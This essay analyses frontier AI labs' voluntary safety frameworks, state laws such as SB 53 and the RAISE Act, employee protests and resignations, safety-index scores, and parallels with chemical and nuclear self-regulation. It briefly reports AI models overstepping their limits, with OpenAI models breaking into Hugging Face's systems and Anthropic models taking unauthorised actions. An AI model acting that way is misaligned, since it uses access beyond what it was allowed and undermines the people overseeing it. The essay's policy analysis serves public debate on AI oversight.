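Anthropic said that much of the new framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. The RSP would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that if every sentence of the RSP could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want fewer and vaguer sentences, and the public might lose the more ambitious document altogether. But the argument also implies that Anthropic did not want its most ambitious promises to be legally binding. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply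 With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company as saying that under SB 53 transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The promise to pause was outside the compliance framework, and Anthropic publicly abandoned that promise two months later.

The division between the two documents has changed. Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP into the compliance framework in February 2026. The move made them harder to find but probably easier to enforce. Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times, partly to match changes in the RSP. It has also taken the earlier versions off its website, so outsiders can read its list of changes but can't check the list against those versions.

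At other companies, there are signs that the law's wording has replaced stricter promises. When Microsoft halved how often it discusses its framework, its changelog gave the reason as "align with regulatory obligations". California requires a review at least once a year, so Microsoft had been exceeding the minimum and cut back to it. When xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, it wrote instead that it applies acceptance criteria "to each identified risk, incorporating a margin of security", which is very close to the wording of Measure 4.1 of the EU Code. But the Code tells companies to define their own criteria, so repeating its wording is a weaker commitment than a numerical limit.

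Two examples do not show a general trend, and both companies may have had other reasons. The examples do show a drawback of basing legislation on voluntary practices. The law can cover companies that had promised nothing, but it also sets an official minimum that companies that had promised more can cut back to.

Gallagher concludes that someone other than the companies should write the standards. She compares AI with accounting, where an independent board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed instructions may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best methods. A proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark would combine the two ideas. Government would set the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of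 achieving them.

### How the companies lobbied

Anthropic has pushed for both weaker and stronger laws. In July 2024 it wrote that it would support California's SB 1047 only if legislators amended the bill. It wanted the state to have less power to act before a catastrophe and to rely mainly on suing companies afterward, and it opposed creating a state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of the changes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI.

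The veto led to SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as less strict than its predecessor. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law, saying it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". That is good evidence that voluntary practice became law, but it also means that Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or made a similar agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a narrower provision that lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

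In New York, the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules but faced pressure from the technology industry, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. The amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million, where the earlier text had allowed $10 million, and the limit for later ones fell to $3 million from $30 million. Clark had criticised the earlier version as too broad and warned that multimillion-dollar fines could hurt smaller companies. His objection does not show that Anthropic caused the cut, since many larger companies also wanted a weaker bill.

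By 2026 the companies and their leaders were also funding opposing political campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Some OpenAI employees have also resisted the company's policy positions.

This record suggests that safety-minded leaders made Anthropic more willing than OpenAI to accept regulation. Anthropic has been most comfortable with laws about transparency, which it already practised, and it initially resisted giving officials power to act before any harm occurred. But in November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, which is more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act provides.

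### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress could still override both state laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that the recommendation included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

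Separately, OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026 when it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses such assessors, so the accord may have brought about agreements that the statute could not. But Congress has not written the accord into law, and like the White House commitments of 2023, it may last only as long as both sides want it to.

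Members of Congress have since proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed as of 4 December.

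## What have employees changed by protest, petition and resignation?

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but by October 2026 it had backed regulation in two states. Some of its researchers say they helped change its position. Since 2024, employees of frontier labs have resigned, signed letters and criticised their executives in public. Belfield's study of AI activism suggests that these employees have a lot of bargaining power because they are hard to replace. They have won much more on some subjects than on others.

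### The Superalignment team leaves OpenAI

In mid-2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of its computing power, which it could not then use to train new products. The team's two leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

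OpenAI seems never to have given the team the computing power it promised. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, at best a tenth of the promised share, and on the oldest hardware.

The departures did not secure the computing power either, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for highly capable AI, resigned in October, and OpenAI broke up his team too. The board created a safety and security committee at the end of May. The departures probably influenced the timing, but OpenAI had also just begun training its next frontier model. Altman sat on the committee until September, so at first it was hardly an independent check on him.

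This episode fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and losing a well-known researcher to a rival with a better reputation for safety is the kind of pressure Amodei describes. OpenAI could have responded by giving its remaining safety researchers the resources it had promised.

Resignations may also have made things harder for the people who stayed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo was a critic describing a company he had left. He suspected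 that others who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could only guess at their reasons.

### The right to criticise an employer

During the same weeks, OpenAI gave way almost completely on its exit agreements. It had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the equity of those who refused, even equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

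The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox then found his signature on company documents that made the threat possible. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual.

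OpenAI had used the terms for years and dropped them within days of their becoming public, so publicity explains this result better than the threat of resignation. The people under the agreements had already left and couldn't threaten to resign. Current employees also had a personal interest, since any of them might one day have to choose between their equity and their freedom to speak. OpenAI's lawyers may have doubted that the terms would survive in court, which would have made the terms easier to give up. In any case, the change did not delay a model or take computing power from a product.

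On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four promises.

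| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks, and no retaliation for it | OpenAI had just dropped most of its bans, and Anthropic limited its own later that year |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to have an internal channel for safety staff |
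| A culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets | No law requires this, but by 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were criticising their employers openly |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | OpenAI made no such promise. California protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, but not those who go to the public |

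In July 2024, after questions from a critic, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October, it committed in version 2.0 of its RSP not to use such agreements to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. The scandal at OpenAI seems to have improved practice at Anthropic, although Anthropic is usually described as the lab that leads on safety.

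Few other companies copied the change. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed seven companies for its safety index and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute noted that OpenAI had done so only after the press exposed its restrictions on criticism. California's law then did more than any company's example to extend some of the protections to the rest of the industry.

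### More than a thousand signatures

By 2026, lab employees were much less afraid to sign a warning. On 28 July, a large group of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that do AI research. They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating this research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. Each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

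The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They did not define the tools. One might let labs that had agreed to limit their training check that none was secretly breaking the agreement.

In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the staff were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Their number soon rose to 1,171, and by September it was more than 1,300.

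This is hard to call a protest, because senior people at the labs signed it. Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, signed, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, did too. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Endorsing it required little of them, because the request was addressed to the government and placed no duty on a lab. A company that fears losing its lead if it slows down alone also has a commercial reason to want a system that would slow its rivals too.

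Some signatories wanted to go further than the statement. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race. Both wrote in a personal capacity. If the statement had included Gao's demand, it would probably have attracted fewer signatures and no company endorsements.

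The July statement may still have made the subject easier to discuss. In September, Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. But other events may also have influenced them. By then, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's had also taken unauthorised actions. Amodei had also worried in public about fast progress for years before his employees signed the statement.

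Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the September proposal. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can do so on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added: "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also thought companies should devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself.

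Zuckerberg has a point, since the signatories' case depends on companies being unable to slow down alone. But a company gives up less by delaying a product than by delaying the training of a model that would keep it at the frontier. Zuckerberg was also answering Amodei's plan and did not mention the July statement. A person could therefore consistently agree with both him and the signatories, wanting the tools to exist but not to use them yet.

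Meta is still a useful test of how much influence senior researchers have. Zhao had signed in July, along with Meta's director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research. They supported pacing tools, but Zuckerberg did not join the other chief executives in September. In November, Yank-Jacobs (2026) still described him as the exception in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, and pointed out that Altman and Amodei had been expressing concern about runaway AI since the 2010s. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic may also have got a better reception because they were asking for something their chief executives had long said they believed in.

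### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

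Researchers, mostly at OpenAI, had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, two senior employees still at Anthropic supported the researcher who resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

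It was unusual for Hubinger and Marks to agree publicly with a colleague who had just accused their employer of acting irresponsibly. In 2024, all the current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. The opinions Hubinger and Marks expressed were not very new. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

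It is harder to find a decision that Coxon changed. Before he resigned, Anthropic had paused some training because of what its models had done in tests. Amodei published his proposal for a coordinated slowdown days after the resignation, and the Associated Press credited researchers' warnings with starting the debate among industry leaders. But a plan that detailed usually takes longer than a few days to write, so Coxon may have affected its reception more than its contents.

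OpenAI certainly continued training. The day after Coxon's post, the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. That was ten days after Heath reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training. Nolan also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion.

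David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which became public in early October, bore more directly on the practices that labs had adopted voluntarily. Robinson had led the writing of the system cards, the safety reports that came out with OpenAI's major launches. He had worked there for three and a half years, which he said made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

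He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where planning is slow and there are layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues' intentions but thought they could not take enough care while the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

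*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this continued work that had begun after the Hugging Face incident, so Robinson can take little credit for it. The reply did not address his main complaint, the pace of launches.

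OpenAI did cancel one launch that week, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson's essay did not cause the decision, which came days before it appeared, but the cancellation shows that internal testing could still stop a release. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because it had found that the model was unreliable and often failed to follow instructions, which customers would have noticed quickly.

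### The Axios account of researchers' influence

On 2 October, Axios published the most detailed case for employee influence, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives, shape their companies' policies and complicate negotiations with the government. She writes that any deal a lab makes with Washington or another lab now also has to satisfy its own top scientists.

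Like Belfield, Curi traces these researchers' power to their scarcity. In 2025, competition for the best of them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. The labs also let them post freely about the AI race, including about their own employers. An investor in OpenAI told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. This is striking from an investor, since investors usually want a company to grow.

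Few employees have this kind of power. A lab that would try hard to keep a leading expert on training models may not try as hard to keep a policy adviser or a safety tester. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and Brundage's team, though Sutskever was as eminent as any researcher in the field. Being hard to replace helps only if executives think that a concession would keep the person, and that it would do the company less harm than losing them.

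Axios's clearest example is the $50 million donation that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised to Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not give the money directly to candidates. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that the group campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules for AI and limits on new data centres.

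Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the donations. At the end of September 2026, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half of the money and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits employees with his decision. The word "distraction" also suggests an internal cause, because an argument among staff distracts a company more than bad press does.

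Brockman's decision may have had other causes. Leading the Future had attracted a lot of outside criticism. OpenAI also signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that same week, and continuing to fund a campaign against regulation would have looked inconsistent. By then, much of the spending had already achieved its purpose, since the group's main target in the primaries, RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores, had lost in June.

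According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and a rival pro-regulation network together spent $21.3 million on that one contest. Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash in October, so losing Brockman's second donation did not leave it short of money for the general election.

The cancellation may not have been final either. In October, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, an article in the Taiwanese financial outlet 鉅亨網, reported a $25 million donation by the Brockmans. It is unclear whether this was the first half of the original promise or a new gift. If it was new, employees had won only a few weeks' delay.

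OpenAI's support for state bills matters more, because it reflects company policy rather than one executive's money. Researchers and other employees told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it towards working with legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Independent audits go further than SB 53, whose authors had removed a similar requirement, so supporting them was a real change of position.

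OpenAI explained the change differently. A spokesperson told Curi that the company had a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly the technology's capabilities were advancing. The timing fits both explanations, since the Hugging Face incident and the petition happened in the same month. The explanations also overlap, because the researchers who first see a model do something dangerous are often the ones who then argue for stricter rules, and executives learn about the danger from them.

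People close to the companies gave Axios a less flattering reason. They said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable, because political opposition to AI was growing and the accidents had drawn more scrutiny, and wanted to shape it in their favour. OpenAI's late support for the California bill fits this well, since a company that endorses a bill just before the decision gets some goodwill and gives up little if the bill was going to pass anyway. But the support could also have come late because of a long argument inside the company.

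The employees had an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI had an interest in denying that its staff could pressure it into changing its positions, so testimony from someone who disliked the result is useful. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Other policymakers were frustrated because AI companies kept opposing proposals and then supporting them. People outside OpenAI evidently believed that its employees had some influence, though this doesn't prove that they caused the change in its positions.

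Researchers' influence at Anthropic also complicated an attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon by making it harder for executives to compromise, according to Axios.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The day before the Axios article appeared, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees. According to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Some of the work involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an AI safety organisation.

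The Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, though OpenAI did not confirm this. The Straits Times reported that all three had been posting about AI safety in the previous weeks (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). In September, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be able to say so.

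Their posts are not good evidence that OpenAI fired them for speaking out. Many other employees had said similar things and kept their jobs, and the company gave a specific reason unrelated to opinions. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. But OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was or whether the information concerned a danger that the public or a regulator should have known about.

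That question matters because the fourth promise in the Right to Warn letter was meant to protect people who disclose confidential information about risks after trying the proper channels without success. It is not known whether the three had tried those channels. If they had, and the information was about a serious risk, their case would be close to what the letter's signatories had in mind. If they had merely been careless with trade secrets during a joint project, any company might have dismissed them.

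In either case, staff who remained could conclude that they were free to say they disagreed with OpenAI, but risked their jobs if they gave outsiders the evidence without permission. Under the agreements OpenAI signed six weeks later, outside assessors will see more confidential information than before, but the company will decide which assessors see it and how much they see.

### Why employees have not won control over training

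Employees have been most successful in seeking freedom to speak, public statements and changes in political position. They have been much less successful in influencing decisions about computing power, the pace of training and the timing of releases. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 shows that staff can sometimes stop a piece of business, but Maven was a single contract that Google could drop without falling behind in AI.

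How much a company stands to lose explains a good deal of this pattern. Brockman could cancel a donation by himself in a day, and OpenAI could release its former staff from their agreements with a letter. A lab that stops training for several months may lose its lead, and with it the customers and researchers who want to be with the best lab. *Pacing the Frontier* also argued that no company could easily slow down alone, so its signatories had in effect accepted their employers' main reason for not slowing down.

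Employees may also disagree more about training than about free speech. It is easy to find a thousand people who want the government to prepare for a possible slowdown, but fewer would support halting their own project, particularly when many of them own shares that could be worth a fortune after a public offering. No petition has shown how many frontier researchers would refuse to work on a training run. Because these researchers are scarce, refusing would give them much more leverage than signing a petition.

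Anthropic's training delay in November is the closest any lab has come to what Coxon and his colleagues seemed to want. It followed months of warnings from staff, some of them very senior, so the warnings probably had some effect. But employees gained no formal right to delay a training run, either at Anthropic or at OpenAI after its pauses in August.

Employees may also lose leverage over time. The people who signed in July warned that AI might soon do much of their own work. If they are right, labs will need employees less just as decisions about training become more dangerous. Employees who want a formal say in those decisions would therefore do better to ask for it now, while executives still have to worry about them leaving.

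## How much of the change can be credited to insiders?

If safety-motivated staff change how their own companies behave, companies with many of them should have better safety practices than companies with few. If they also change the industry, other companies should catch up. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year, allows a rough test of both predictions.

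### Do labs with more insiders score higher?

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best. They used absolute standards, so every company could have got an A, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points, with 4 for an A, 2 for a C and 0 for an F. It averaged the points in each area, then averaged the six areas.

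The table adds the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 0.98 | 0.87 |
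| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 0.33 |

The ranking fits the first prediction fairly well. Anthropic, which insiders founded, comes first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have both employed safety researchers for years. At the other end, the experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years and supported California's SB 1047, so a worried founder doesn't seem to be enough if few people at the company work on safety.

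However, the institute did not count safety staff, and the causation could be reversed, since researchers who care about safety prefer companies that already take it seriously. Size does not explain the ranking, because Google, Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic and scored lower. Public scrutiny may explain part of the ranking. Journalists and officials watch the leading American labs most closely, although xAI has had plenty of bad press without improving.

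The survey is a more serious problem. The five companies that answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Answering gives the experts more evidence to credit, and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the winter edition answered its survey. xAI answered then but not in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Companies with good practices also have more reason to answer, so it is hard to say how much the survey itself affects the scores.

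The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns on AI. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute says it publishes the index to improve companies' incentives, and in a video on its website its president, Max Tegmark, discusses how to drive a "race to the top". A higher score may therefore reflect pressure from the index, with no help from insiders.

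### Have the other labs caught up?

Six rivals appear in all three editions. On average, they scored 1.45 points below Anthropic in summer 2025, 1.20 below that winter and 1.39 below in summer 2026. Five of the six came a little closer over the year, but xAI fell so far behind that the average hardly changed. Anthropic's score stayed the same, although in a race to the top it should have risen as Anthropic looked for new ways to stay ahead. The experts may have expected more of every company as models became more dangerous, which would hide some real progress. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators in 2026, so changes of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

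Meta improved the most after the winter edition, rising from sixth place to fourth. The experts noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had come from OpenAI, so this may be a case of staff carrying ideas between labs. But Meta published its fuller safety framework in April 2026, after California's law took effect, and the law could explain that part of the improvement just as well.

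Even an insider who runs a lab may have limited influence. The experts found a gap between what Demis Hassabis says about AI in public and how Google behaves politically, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, but he presumably does not control Google's lobbying.

By June 2026 the four highest-scoring labs had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. One expert blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their exceptions for competitors in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise, but Anthropic had already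 widened its own exception in October 2024. Anyone who credits Anthropic for if-then commitments because it published first should also give it some of the blame for the exceptions.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks nevertheless rose from C+ to B- in the edition that covered its retreat from its most demanding promise. The experts also valued its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review.

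### The chemical industry's code

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care program in October 1989, when public opinion of it was poor and getting worse. Members of the trade association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution, and each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

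King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with non-members using official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The researchers first adjusted for how toxic each chemical was. They divided the pounds of each chemical a plant released by the smallest accidental spill that companies must report, which is one pound for highly toxic chemicals and 5,000 for fairly harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, and added the results. A plant that released two pounds of a highly toxic chemical and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 2 ÷ 1 + 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 3. They then estimated the expected score for a plant of that size, in that part of the industry, in that year. If the expected score was 2, the plant was dirtier than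 its peers. They then checked whether members or non-members improved faster.

Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with its own record. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that membership brought no visible improvement than that it did harm.

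The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad when all can point to the same programme. Safety frameworks could have a similar effect on job candidates and customers who check only that a company has one.

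Later research on Responsible Care has not been much more favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and corrected for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) class both studies as evidence that the programme was counterproductive. The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, reports no discernible average effect on emissions. King is more positive. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

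The certification result matters for AI because several people want auditors to check whether labs follow their frameworks. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its code, but if the code sets no emission limits, the company may be able to follow it and still pollute as much as before.

### Inspections in the nuclear industry

American nuclear power has a better record. Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how it worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry,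 including staff from other companies' plants who joined for a single inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more weeks on preparation and review.

INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president showed every grade to the heads of all 26 power companies in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's insurance company could also see the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums.

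Private criticism did not always work. In December 1984, inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO arranged more inspections and meetings but was still dissatisfied. Its concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to order the plant shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

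Over three decades, the nuclear industry greatly reduced its automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth study of this change, which its publisher describes as a surprising success for self-regulation. But every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, though POGO, an American watchdog group, argued that the regulator deferred far too much to the industry in the 1980s. The evidence for INPO's effect is therefore weaker than INPO's reputation suggests.

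People also disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal (2010) credited the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private reviews by peers, and dismissed costly penalties and federal authority as explanations. The Peach Bottom case suggests this is only partly right, since peers found the problems but a regulator had to close the plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that INPO sometimes persuaded companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems.

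### Is AI more like chemicals or nuclear power?

The table compares the conditions that could explain the difference.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Expert teams at every site every two years | Outside assessors at some labs, by agreement |
| Comparison | No common grades | Grades that all the chief executives saw | Public rankings, based mostly on documents |
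| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance, shutdown by the regulator | State and EU fines, EU recalls, occasional federal orders |
| Shared liability | Shared reputation only | Shared reputation and shared costs after an accident | Partly shared reputation |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |

In 2023, frontier AI was close to the chemical industry on nearly all of these. On inspection, it has since moved closer to the nuclear industry, now that Anthropic has given METR's researchers the same access as an employee. Insiders helped bring about that change. METR left comparisons between companies out of its public risk report, but an assessor could still show chief executives each other's results privately, as INPO does.

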